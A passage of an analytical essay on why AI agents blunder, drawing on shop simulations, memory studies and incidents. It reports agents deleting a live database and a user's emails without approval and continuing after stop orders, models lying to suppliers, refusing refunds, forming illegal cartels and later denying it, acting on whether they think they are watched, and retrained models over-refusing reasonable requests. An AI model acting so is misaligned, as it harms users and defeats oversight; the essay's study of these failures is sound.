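A newer model has since made a similar mistake. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July, and backups saved only part of the data. The missing-knowledge account would predict that this kind of error persists in a more capable model, as it did here. But we can't tell from two incidents how often such errors happen, or whether they are becoming rarer per hour of agent work.

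### A real shop and a simulated one

The Andon Labs shop in San Francisco is a different sort of test, because a shopkeeper has to learn what people in one neighbourhood will buy. Luna, the agent in charge, had instructions to make a profit. bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's April 2026 reporting, reports an early loss of about $13,000. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) summarises a September report by SFGate, a local news site that visited the shop, as no customers, nothing useful and money disappearing fast.

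In Andon Labs' simulated vending business, by contrast, agents running on recent models make money. On the missing-knowledge account, this is because a simulation's programmers must decide how customers respond to prices and stock, and an agent can discover those rules by trial and error. The simulation cannot contain facts about a San Francisco street that its programmers never knew. Narayanan also proposed this comparison between simulation and the real world, since a skill that works in the first but fails in the second has not carried over.

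Two of Luna's early mistakes fit this explanation. It ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few staff for busy weekend hours. It could not have found in any document how many candle scents the neighbourhood wanted, although a small first order would have given it some idea. It corrected the schedule after talking to the staff. In Hayek's terms, the employees were the people on the spot and Luna was the planning board. Luna managed them over Slack and had to ask them for photographs to see the shop.

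The overall losses are much harder to interpret because the shop differs from the simulation in many other ways. Rent is $7,500 a month, or about $250 a day, and Luna calculated that the shop needed to bring in about $500 a day to break even. SFist reports that Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and that its founders told reporters they did not expect the business to make much money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose in the shop beyond marketing for Andon Labs. An agent that knew everything about the neighbourhood might still lose money selling candles and board games at that rent.

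Other accounts of the shop suggest causes unrelated to local facts. Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) says the episode also showed that agents struggle to act without a direct prompt. An agent that waits for prompts can neglect a failing shop even when it has the sales figures.

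There is also no human shopkeeper to compare Luna with. New shops run by people often lose money in their first months, and a person with the same lease and budget might have done no better. t3n's *KI-Agentin als Chefin* (2026) ("AI agent as boss") reports that the staff are content despite the losses, so Luna is not failing at every part of the job. To find out how much local knowledge matters, Andon Labs could give Luna advice from someone who has run a shop on the same street, keep everything else the same and see whether sales improve. So far, the shop shows that success in a simulation does not guarantee success on a real street, but it does not show that missing knowledge caused the losses.

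### Whether the agents could have asked

These agents could easily have found out many of the facts they lacked. Luna's staff were on Slack, Crane was there to ask, and the first version of Claudius could have looked up what a tungsten cube cost. Critics of the missing-knowledge account can therefore say that it is incomplete, because it does not explain why an agent did not try to find out what it could easily have learned. The reason may be an eagerness to get on with the request, a forgotten instruction or poor reasoning about risk.

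Defenders can reply that people learn what to ask from experience. A newcomer to a large code base could ask thousands of questions, and most of the answers would be useless. Experienced developers ask the few that matter because something once went wrong when they or a colleague didn't. For example, the odd line of code in METR's trial may give a newcomer no reason to ask about it, and the people who know its history may not think to mention it or may find it hard to explain. Similarly, Crane had no reason to suspect that his token could delete anything.

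This reply is convincing where nothing signals that a fact is missing, but less so for the PocketOS deletion. Checking what else depends on something before permanently deleting it is sensible at any company, and a model can learn this from books and published accounts of accidents. The agent only needed to notice that it did not know whether the storage was shared, and that the deletion might be impossible to undo.

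Researchers could test the reply by giving an agent the same task many times under two conditions. In one, they would tell it a specific fact, such as that staging and the live system share a volume. In the other, they would tell it only to check what depends on a thing before deleting it. If the general instruction prevented nearly as many accidents as the specific fact did, a lack of local experience would not have been the problem. If agents given only the instruction kept checking the wrong things, the defenders would be right.

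The forced checks in Project Vend came close to the second condition. They gave Claudius no facts about any particular product, yet Anthropic thought they helped a great deal, which supports the critics. But Anthropic's staff knew which checks to require partly because they had watched the first shop lose money. The checks therefore still relied on experience, even if the agent itself did not need to have it.

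## The case for trained helpfulness

A model can state a rule and still break it, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. According to the trained-helpfulness account, many blunders follow this pattern because the agent's habit of agreeing overrides its knowledge. If so, researchers should be able to reduce the blunders by making the agent more willing to refuse, without teaching it anything else.

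### False letters about drugs

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, tested this with medical advice. Many drugs have both a brand name and a generic name. Tylenol, for instance, is acetaminophen. The researchers asked five language models for a persuasive letter telling people that a brand-name drug had new side effects and that they should take the generic instead. The advice makes no sense, because a patient who followed it would still be taking the drug they were trying to avoid.

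The test covered 50 drugs, with names ranging from very common to much rarer in training text. The team had already found that all five models could match brand names to generic names almost perfectly. A model that wrote the letter therefore had the information needed to tell that the letter was false.

OpenAI's GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, wrote it for 47. The larger Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times.

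Chen and colleagues then changed the prompt in two ways. In one version, they told the models they were allowed to refuse. GPT-4o refused 31 times out of 50 and GPT-4 refused 32 times, although the new sentence contained nothing about drugs. The Llama models behaved much as before. In another version, they asked the models to recall which brand and generic names match before answering, which helped GPT-4 and Llama 3 8B most. With both additions, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused and gave the right reason 47 times out of 50. Llama 3 70B refused 46 times and GPT-4o-mini 31 times.

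The effect of permission is the best evidence for trained helpfulness. The two large OpenAI models had the same knowledge before and after, but one sentence permitting them to refuse took them from never refusing to refusing most of the time. The effect of the recall hint is harder to interpret. A model that does better when reminded of a fact had failed to use it, and weak reasoning could cause that as easily as eagerness to please. Chen and colleagues also describe the hint in one place as an instruction to recall the relationship and in another as telling the models outright that the names meant the same drug, which would have supplied the fact as well as a reminder.

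A model can refuse more often without understanding more. With both additions in the prompt, Llama 3 8B refused 33 of the 50 requests without giving the correct reason, up from one before the additions. It may have become more reluctant without ever connecting the two names.

The researchers also further trained GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on 300 examples of good refusals, all about drug names. They then tested both models on requests about cancer drugs that were not in the examples, and on requests with the same flaw about singers, writers and places, such as treating a writer and the writer's pseudonym as two people. On the cancer drugs, GPT-4o-mini had refused 12 requests in 100 before the training. Afterwards it refused all 100 and gave the right reason for 79. Llama 3 8B went from 30 refusals to 99, with the right reason for 70. Results in the other subjects were similar. Examples about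 drugs cannot have taught a model anything about pseudonyms, so the training must have changed a general tendency. The models' scores on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

But some of what the retrained models learned was just caution. Chen and colleagues gave them 20 reasonable requests, based on things like real safety recalls and government announcements. GPT-4o-mini refused five and Llama 3 8B refused eight. The researchers consider this a fair balance because the models explained each refusal, but turning down a quarter or more of reasonable requests is still a problem.

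The study shows that a disposition can override a fact, but not that helpfulness training created the disposition. All five models had been through such training, and the researchers had no untrained model for comparison. Even that comparison would be hard to interpret. An untrained model might also write all 50 letters, because a letter is the natural text to follow a request for one. In that case, the later training would have failed to remove the compliance rather than created it.

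The five models also date from 2023 and 2024, and they answered without the lengthy reasoning that newer models can do first. Chen and colleagues think that such reasoning may help. A larger study, from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai and published in February 2026, suggests that the weakness remains. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes how nine leading models, given more than a million prompts, sometimes repeated false medical claims that appeared in realistic hospital notes or social media discussions. This failure is somewhat different, because the models were passing on a falsehood from a document. It is closer to Claudius believing forged minutes of a board meeting. We could attribute it to disposition only if we also knew that each model rejects the same claim when asked about it directly.

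### Turning sycophancy up and down inside a model

Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025) describes a more direct way to alter one trait in a language model than prompting or extra training, which can change many things at once. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers had a model answer the same questions with instructions to be sycophantic and with instructions not to be. They averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted the second average from the first. The result, a persona vector, is the direction in which the activations move when the model becomes more sycophantic. Adding some of this vector to the activations while the model writes makes its answers more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes them less so. The researchers found similar vectors for malice and making things up.

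The researchers tested two small models with public weights. When further training had made a model more sycophantic, subtracting the sycophancy vector afterwards undid much of the change, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Adding the vector during the further training and removing it afterwards worked better. Because the vector already supplied the sycophancy, training did less to build it into the model itself. The model ended up less sycophantic than it otherwise would have been and kept more of its general ability.

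This suggests that sycophancy is at least partly separable from what a model knows. An experiment could run the same model in a shop like Claudius's, with the same customers and the vector turned down. If the agent still quoted correct costs but stopped giving things away, missing knowledge could hardly have been the cause. The slight loss of general ability would complicate the result, because the agent might lose money for new reasons. The vector also might not affect the relevant behaviour. The researchers found it by having models answer questions in a chat, and paying a dishonest supplier may not involve flattery.

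### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs has put dozens of models through the same simulated business, though it has not run that experiment. *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current set-up, which replaced an earlier version of the test. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, pays $2 a day for the location and has a year to make money. It searches for suppliers, bargains with them by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. A program decides how much customers buy, based on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after agreeing to a deal. Even reliable suppliers can go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A run takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

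This simulation has some advantages over Project Vend for testing the trained-helpfulness account. Simulated customers keep asking for favours, and each model faces a market built to the same rules. The instructions also make clear whom the agent should help. They tell it to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year, and that nothing else will count. An agent that still overpays suppliers or believes their stories is either acting against a clear instruction or failing to understand the situation.

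In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They can email each other, trade and send money, but Andon Labs scores each agent on its own balance.

The behavior of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 largely fits this account. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs as saying that the model trusted its environment and its suppliers too much. It once paid a supplier before receiving the order details, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6.

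Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 behaved very differently. It got a 40 percent discount from one supplier by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. In fact it was buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier, according to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models. Its review of the year listed not paying refunds among its successful strategies. In the Arena it recruited its rivals into a price-fixing cartel, and Futurism reports that it also steered them towards expensive suppliers and later denied doing so.

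A few months earlier, another Claude model had given away a PlayStation and a live fish in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Both models had been through Anthropic's helpfulness training, so such training doesn't make an agent soft with everyone in every setting. The results may differ because the agents were trying to please different people. An agent that mainly wants to satisfy whoever wrote its instructions will squeeze suppliers when those instructions demand profit, while one that mainly wants to satisfy whoever wrote to it last will give away stock. But the instructions and the models both differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered.

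The table covers some of the models Andon Labs has tested. It gives each model's average final balance when trading alone, and what Andon Labs has reported about the model's conduct, alone or in the Arena. The later results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Model | Average balance, trading alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
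| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, did not fix prices |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made up rival quotes, paid almost no refunds, proposed or joined cartels in all six Arena games |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Made up rival quotes, paid no refunds, fixed prices |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds, did not fix prices |
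| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Paid refunds, broke two truces with rivals |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing about thirty times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Lied to suppliers, avoided refunds, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, paid all refunds |

Honesty and profit have no simple relationship. The most profitable model never lied, but the second most profitable did. GPT-5.5 earned less by trading alone than any other model in the table, but it beat Opus 4.7 when they competed in the Arena.

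All of these models could also do much better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year, roughly four times what GPT-6 Astra made. The estimate is of what the simulation allows, and does not come from anyone playing it.

### An honest model that fell for scams

Claude Opus 4.8 is the benchmark's best evidence linking blunders to an agreeable character. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this model behaved better than Opus 4.7 but performed much worse. Andon Labs found none of the lying or bullying it had seen in other recent Claude models, and although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, it did so less often than they had. But it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had. In one run it paid over $9,000 for a "membership" that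 a supplier was pushing. It also bargained poorly, accepting prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated.

Anthropic's training may have made the model nicer and therefore gullible. That could explain why it paid too much and fell for scams, since a nicer agent would be reluctant to press people for a lower price or accuse them of lying. But a wish to please people doesn't explain several of its other failures. It often left the machine mostly empty, and it rewrote one strategy document about a hundred times in a run. In the Arena it priced Coke well above its competitors and refused to lower the price even after sales had stopped, on the theory that this was "premium positioning". It was also not especially agreeable towards rivals, whom it threatened with a price war if they undercut an agreed price.

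The model also did better when Andon Labs had it reason less, with no change to its training, which suggests that its character was not the whole problem. An agent can also be honest without being gullible. GPT-5.5 cited real prices to its suppliers, and GPT-6 Astra earned more than any other model without telling a lie.

### Knowing that price-fixing is illegal

The clearest examples of agents acting against their own knowledge come from price-fixing. Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that the model later proposed similar arrangements anyway, in which rivals would divide up the products or agree on minimum prices. Over all its runs, it broke 11 truces with its rivals.

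Claude Fable 5 was even more explicit in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), where its logged reasoning ruled out price-fixing as unethical and illegal "even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a rival and reasoned that this could pass as stabilising the market. In the five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model to start a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its invitations, but GPT-5.5 never did. In other business simulations that Andon Labs runs internally, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

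These cases are stronger evidence than the drug letters. A model that wrote a false letter may never have connected the two names, but Opus 5 and Fable 5 raised the legal problem themselves before going ahead, so more knowledge of competition law would not have helped. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. The two Opus models differed in how they used their knowledge, since it is hard to believe that Opus 5.5 knew some law that Opus 5 had missed.

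Dispositions matter a great deal, but the trained-helpfulness account may not describe the one at work here. Nobody asked Opus 5 to fix prices, and its customers would have objected. It was arguably being helpful to whoever wrote its instructions, who wanted money and had said "whatever it takes". But the behaviour may equally come from a different kind of training, in which a program scores how well an agent completes a task and rewards high scores. An agent trained that way may have learned to pursue a stated number and ignore whatever doesn't affect it. Opus 5 seemed to reason this way in one run, when it argued that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and carried no clear penalty. TechRepublic reports that complaints to the management in the simulation always got the same automatic reply, and that nobody ever intervened.

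The models may also have been right to think that none of this mattered. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation, and Andon Labs says that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation too. A person who forms a cartel in a board game has not failed to apply what they know about competition law. Still, Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend more on how easy an act would be to detect than on how much harm it would do.

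Opus 4.8 gave similar reasons. It turned down a cartel, seemingly to avoid a punishment that the simulation might contain, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. Two models can therefore make the same choice for different reasons, and the one trying to avoid punishment may choose differently once it concludes that nobody is watching.

### Generosity was cheap and credulity was expensive

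An AI shopkeeper that is too helpful could lose money by being too generous to its customers or by believing what its suppliers say. The simulation suggests that the two cost very different amounts.

Refunds cost the models little in the Arena. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each received hundreds of refund requests for faulty goods. GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none, yet GPT-5.5 finished with more money. TechRepublic reports that over six later games, GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds, about $109 a game, and still beat Opus 5, which paid $8.54. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, puts the final balances in the July Arena round at about $7,400 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $7,000 for Opus 5, so the refunds equalled less than 2 percent of the winner's balance. Andon Labs has valued refusing refunds at no more than about $424 a run. Even that amount would account for only a small part of the differences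 between models.

An agent could lose far more by believing a supplier. Opus 4.8 paid more than twenty times that upper limit for a "membership", which is more than most models have in the bank at the end of the year. Paying double for stock is less dramatic, but it reduces the profit on every can the machine sells.

This counts against the simplest version of the trained-helpfulness account, in which agents lose money because they are nice to customers. But generosity costs little partly because of how Andon Labs built the simulation. A refund is limited to what the customer paid, and a customer with a faulty item has a fair claim to one, so paying it is not a sign of weakness. The simulated customers respond to prices and complain about goods, but they don't persistently try to persuade the agent, as the journalists did in the newsroom, where generosity soon put the shop in the red.

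If credulity costs the most, it matters whether it is a disposition. An agent might pay a swindler because it tends to believe people, or because it is bad at telling swindlers from honest suppliers. We can distinguish the two by counting how often it pays dishonest suppliers and how often it turns away honest ones. A trusting agent pays many dishonest suppliers but turns away few honest ones. Making it more suspicious would lead it to turn away more of both, much as the retrained models in the drug study refused more false requests and also more reasonable ones. An agent with poor judgement makes both kinds of error, and making it more or less suspicious overall would not fix that.

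Claude Fable 5.2 seems to have been too suspicious. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) ("AI runs a vending machine for a year, Claude guesses it's an exam and comes 12th") summarises a post by Andon Labs about this model, which suspected all year that it was taking a test. When a supplier went out of business, it took this for a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as exam questions. It was partly right, as the simulation does contain dishonest suppliers and awkward customers. But it placed only small orders, so it couldn't get wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Making an agent like Opus 4.8 more distrustful therefore isn't enough, because it has to distrust the right people.

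This makes the credulity in Vending-Bench look at least partly like poor judgement. Opus 4.8 believed suppliers it should have doubted, but it stood firm against rivals and customers when it should have lowered its prices. A merely agreeable agent would be unlikely to do both. But trusting whatever text arrives could be a separate disposition from wanting to please. In much of a model's training, the text it receives is an honest request with accurate background information, and a model that doubted it would score worse. A model trained this way would learn to take emails and documents at face value, and it might keep doing so in a market where some of the people writing to it are dishonest. The hospital notes also fit this explanation. The most helpful figure would be how often Opus 4.8 turned away honest suppliers, which Andon Labs has not reported.

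### What else differed between the runs

Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differ in how they were built, their training data, how long they reason and what developers trained them to do, and outsiders know few of the details. Any of these differences may explain why one model trusts suppliers more than another. The drug study avoids this problem because it changed the prompt and kept the model the same.

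The results also vary a lot from run to run. Andon Labs averages only five or six runs per model and reports Opus 5's balance as $11,182, plus or minus about $2,100. Opus 5's $245 lead over Opus 4.7 therefore means very little. GPT-6 Astra leads both by more than $4,000, which is more convincing. In the Arena, a model's result also depends on its opponents. Opus 5 may have fixed prices more often than Opus 5.5 partly because its rivals were more willing to join in.

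Andon Labs carefully addresses one alternative explanation, that a model that misquotes a price may have forgotten it. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. Opus 5.5 clearly lied by this standard. In one run it multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were what its previous distributor had charged. Nobody has tested credulity as strictly, by checking whether the warning signs of a scam were still in the context window when the agent paid.

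The simulation's instructions also differ from those in the shops in Anthropic's offices and the newsroom. The words "whatever it takes" may curb an agent's urge to please, but they may also push a well-behaved agent into lying. Andon Labs could find out by running the same model with and without those words, against the same suppliers. If the milder instruction brought back the gifts and stopped the lies, the same eagerness to please would explain both.

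Finally, the newest models may have too much information about the test for it to stay useful. 新智元 reports that Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper, including that each product has a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price changes. A real shopkeeper has no such document. Fable 5.2 still came 12th, which counts against the view that agents fail mainly because they lack facts about their surroundings.

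## The case for memory limits

An agent can also lack a fact that it once had. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a well-known version of this argument in his June 2025 essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argued that people are useful at work more because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice than because of their raw intelligence. A language model may do a job passably on its first day, but it is no better after six months, and its employer has no good way to teach it. It lacks continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends.

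Patel compared this to a way of teaching the saxophone. A student plays until the first mistake, and the teacher then sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has also never played, reads the notes and tries. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become. Patel granted that a model learns during a session, but it loses what it learned when the session ends, and he doubted that a written summary could preserve it in most kinds of work.

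In December 2025 he predicted that AI companies would soon release early forms of continual learning, but that matching people at it would take another five to ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told him on the podcast in February 2026 that the lack of continual learning might not be an obstacle at all, since models already learn from the text in their context windows and developers can make the windows longer. Amodei's argument depends on models making good use of whatever is in a long window.

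Patel's argument is mostly about skill, such as the experienced rose buyer's ability to judge a grower's promises, which may be impossible to write down in a note. Losing plain facts is a narrower problem and much easier to study.

### Where a fact can get lost

Suppose the manager of the garden centre writes to the agent that the rose delivery is cancelled unless the grower confirms by Friday. The message can affect what the agent promises a customer the following week only if the agent sees it, it is stored, any summary keeps the relevant part, a search retrieves it at the right moment, and the model applies it. The fact can get lost at any of these stages.

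The agent may never see the message, because the manager sent it to a channel the agent doesn't read. This is missing knowledge, and the later stages never happen.

In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) built tests for the stages after that and ran them on four memory systems, which are programs that save information from an agent's conversations and look it up later. One of them, Mem0, uses a language model to decide what to save. It handled single sentences but often left out details of longer descriptions. A system can also discard a new fact because it wrongly classifies it as contradicting a saved one, for example by failing to record that somebody likes burgers because it already has a note that he likes pizza.

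Summaries tend to lose conditions. In one test, a character called Thorne built clockwork automatons only when his motivation was at least 8 out of 10. The system kept the details about the automatons and a motivation chart on his wall but dropped the threshold. When asked whether Thorne would start an automaton at 5 out of 10, the model answered that he probably wouldn't, but might tinker. Similarly, a summary could easily reduce "off unless the grower confirms by Friday" to "rose delivery uncertain".

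Retrieval usually works by similarity of meaning, so it can miss a memory that matters but doesn't resemble the question. One system had separate notes that Carlos loves rainy afternoons, that rainy afternoons make him bake banana bread, and that banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. When asked what Carlos ends up doing on the afternoons he loves, the system retrieved the first note and one about a woman who wears bright scarves on foggy mornings, and the model guessed that he backs up his files.

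Finally, a model can have the relevant fact available and fail to use it. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that correctly saves a user's peanut allergy and later recommends pad thai topped with crushed peanuts.

### The deleted emails

The best-known case of an agent apparently forgetting an instruction happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her email. Willison (2026) reproduces her account from X. She had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she said so. This had worked well on a "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her "original instruction". It began deleting emails in bulk. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the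 computer hosting it and shut it down.

The explanation is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* points out that Yue had given her instruction only in the chat. Compaction shortens the chat, but the instruction would have survived if she had put it in MEMORY.md, a file of standing notes. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* adds that other users have reported losing days of context to compaction without warning.

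But the public evidence for it is mostly Yue's own account. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says the outlet could not independently verify what happened to her inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also describes the events as reported, and lists a single news article as its source. Yue posted screenshots of the agent's commands and of her attempts to stop it. The summary that replaced the older chat could settle the matter. If it omits the instruction, she is right about how the deletions began.

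Even then, the lost instruction would not explain why the agent carried on after Yue told it to stop. According to Willison's description of the screenshots, she asked at 6:00 pm what was going on, then sent three orders to stop within three minutes, the last of them "STOP OPENCLAW". These messages were new, so the earlier compaction could not have removed them. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenClaw's built-in stop command is just the word "stop". Perhaps the software didn't recognise her longer messages as that command and held them until the model had finished what it was doing, so the model did not receive them in time. If it did receive them in time and carried on anyway, the cause was something other than memory.

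Yue wasn't sure that compaction fully explained the deletions. When somebody suggested that the agent had standing instructions to be proactive, she replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed some. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that this was the part she hadn't figured out yet. A leftover instruction of that kind might have led the agent to start deleting even with her order still in its context.

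The agent's own explanation seems to contradict hers, but it doesn't settle whether the instruction was lost. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* prints the exchange. She asked whether the agent remembered her telling it not to act without approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Taken literally, this means the instruction was never lost. But her question restated the instruction, so the agent had it in its context again by the time it answered, and a model that tends to agree would say yes even if the instruction had been lost earlier.

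Memory loss is still the most likely reason the deletions began, because the agent had followed the same procedure on the smaller inbox and the obvious difference was size. But memory loss isn't a complete explanation. An agent that has forgotten a ban on deleting is in the same position as one that was never given a ban, and it could still ask before deleting hundreds of someone's emails. Neither this agent nor the one that deleted PocketOS's database asked first.

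### What happens when the fact is put back

If a missing memory caused a mistake, putting the memory back should prevent it. Garg and colleagues looked for the causes of mistakes without putting any memories back. They had a language model, GPT-5-mini, answer questions with whatever notes the memory system retrieved. The same model then acted as a grader, checking everything stored and everything retrieved to find where each needed fact had gone missing. If the fact had been stored and retrieved but the answer was still wrong, the grader counted a reasoning failure.

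To check the grader, the researchers reviewed by hand 100 answers involving 364 separate facts. By their count, the systems had failed to store 56 of these facts, lost essential details of 52 and failed to retrieve 106. The model had used the remaining 150 correctly, so none of the errors in this sample was a reasoning failure.

Reasoning failures did turn up elsewhere in the tests. When asked about a person who was not in the memory store, the model sometimes replied that it had no memory of them and then answered from somebody else's habits. But some of the published examples look more like damaged memories. Nacho, a terrier, barked at passers-by only from an upstairs balcony. The model predicted that he would probably run upstairs and bark. Garg and colleagues call this a reasoning failure, but the summary that the model saw had "usually" in place of "only".

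The low number of reasoning failures also reflects the questions, which were designed to make memory systems fail. Most are easy once the agent has the right note, but real work is rarely that simple. An agent that finds a note about a cancelled delivery, for example, may still have to figure out which customers to call.

Feng and colleagues did put the fact back, and their tasks require more of the model. They placed 1,000 preferences and personal facts about 50 invented users in chat histories. Each had three versions, in which the user stated it outright, mentioned it in passing while asking for help with something else, or only hinted at it through behaviour. They then ran two tests in separate sessions. In one, they asked the model a direct question, such as whether the user had any seasonal allergies. In the other, they set a task in which the answer should matter, such as planning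 a spring picnic, without mentioning allergies. Without the chat histories, the models answered fewer than 3 percent of the direct questions correctly, so they could not have passed by guessing.

The most detailed analysis was of Mem0 paired with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Across all three versions, the pair could state the user's preference about 60 percent of the time. In 722 cases, it stated the preference when asked but did not act on it in the task. The researchers reran each of these cases with the original passage of conversation in the prompt, and then with the preference in a plain sentence, such as "This user has a pollen allergy".

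| How the user had expressed the preference | Failures | Fixed by the original passage | Fixed only by the plain sentence | Still failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 273 | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% |
| Mentioned in passing | 168 | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% |
| Hinted at | 281 | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% |
| All | 722 | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% |

A better memory would not have fixed the 16.2 percent of cases, about 117, that still failed. Memory can at most give a model the right fact, in plain words, when it needs it. The researchers had already done that, and the model still planned an unsuitable picnic. It may not have connected pollen with sitting in a field, which is weak reasoning, or it may habitually give everyone the same standard answer.

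The 53 percent are harder to classify. The passage was in the prompt, but the model didn't identify the preference in it. A model better at reading would have succeeded with the same passage, and this model would have succeeded if the memory system had recorded the preference plainly. It is fair to call this either a memory problem or a reasoning problem. Either way, perfect recall of the original conversations would have fixed fewer than a third of these failures.

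This matters for Amodei's reply to Patel, because a longer window gives the model that kind of recall. Feng and colleagues also gave several models the whole chat history. By the paper's totals, a history averaged about 30,000 tokens, which fits easily in every tested model's window, so these models needed neither compaction nor search. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was the best at using what it recalled, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could state. GPT-4o-mini managed 16.3 percent with the full history and 54.6 percent with Mem0, even though Mem0 showed it far less text. A short list of relevant facts seems more useful to a weak model than a complete record.

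In a third study, most errors occurred even when the model had the relevant information in view. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) tested one memory system on 841 simple questions about long conversations. The system failed on 312, and in only 29 of these was the relevant information missing from the text given to the model. In the rest, the model answered wrongly or declined to answer. The study is small and has a single author, and it probably understates memory failures, since for many of the refusals the text may have held only part of the answer. Still, the share of errors that remain when the fact is in view ranges from none in Garg's hand-checked sample to about nine-tenths here. This share depends so heavily on the model, the memory store and the questions that we can't use these figures to estimate how often agents in real jobs fail because they forget.

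Garg and colleagues also found, in support of Patel, that giving the memory systems a stronger language model to write and manage the notes mostly failed to improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it, because the stronger model could write longer notes that cluttered the agent's context. Storing every conversation word for word removed the summary failures but made scattered facts harder to retrieve. At least in these systems, a stronger model did not make up for a badly designed memory. Most of the models they compared were small, though, and a leading model might organise its notes better.

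### More reasoning and less memory

Memory loss is a more plausible explanation for an agent's mistakes when the agent does worse with more reasoning. Andon Labs compared Claude Opus 4.8's "High" and "Max" reasoning settings in Vending-Bench 2. At Max, the model produced about five times as many reasoning tokens but earned much less than at High.

Andon Labs hypothesizes that the extra reasoning left less room for the agent's memory. Reasoning takes up space in the context window, so longer reasoning fills the window sooner and the scaffold has to compact it more often. Each compaction can lose a supplier's price or the reason for a decision. The logs contain more than twice as many compactions at Max.

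The comparison is good evidence because it used the same model in the same simulated business, so neither missing knowledge nor trained helpfulness easily explains the difference. If poor reasoning were the main problem, we would expect more reasoning to help. The agent's notes also suggest forgetting. The agent kept about a dozen that overlapped, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE", as if it had forgotten that the first existed.

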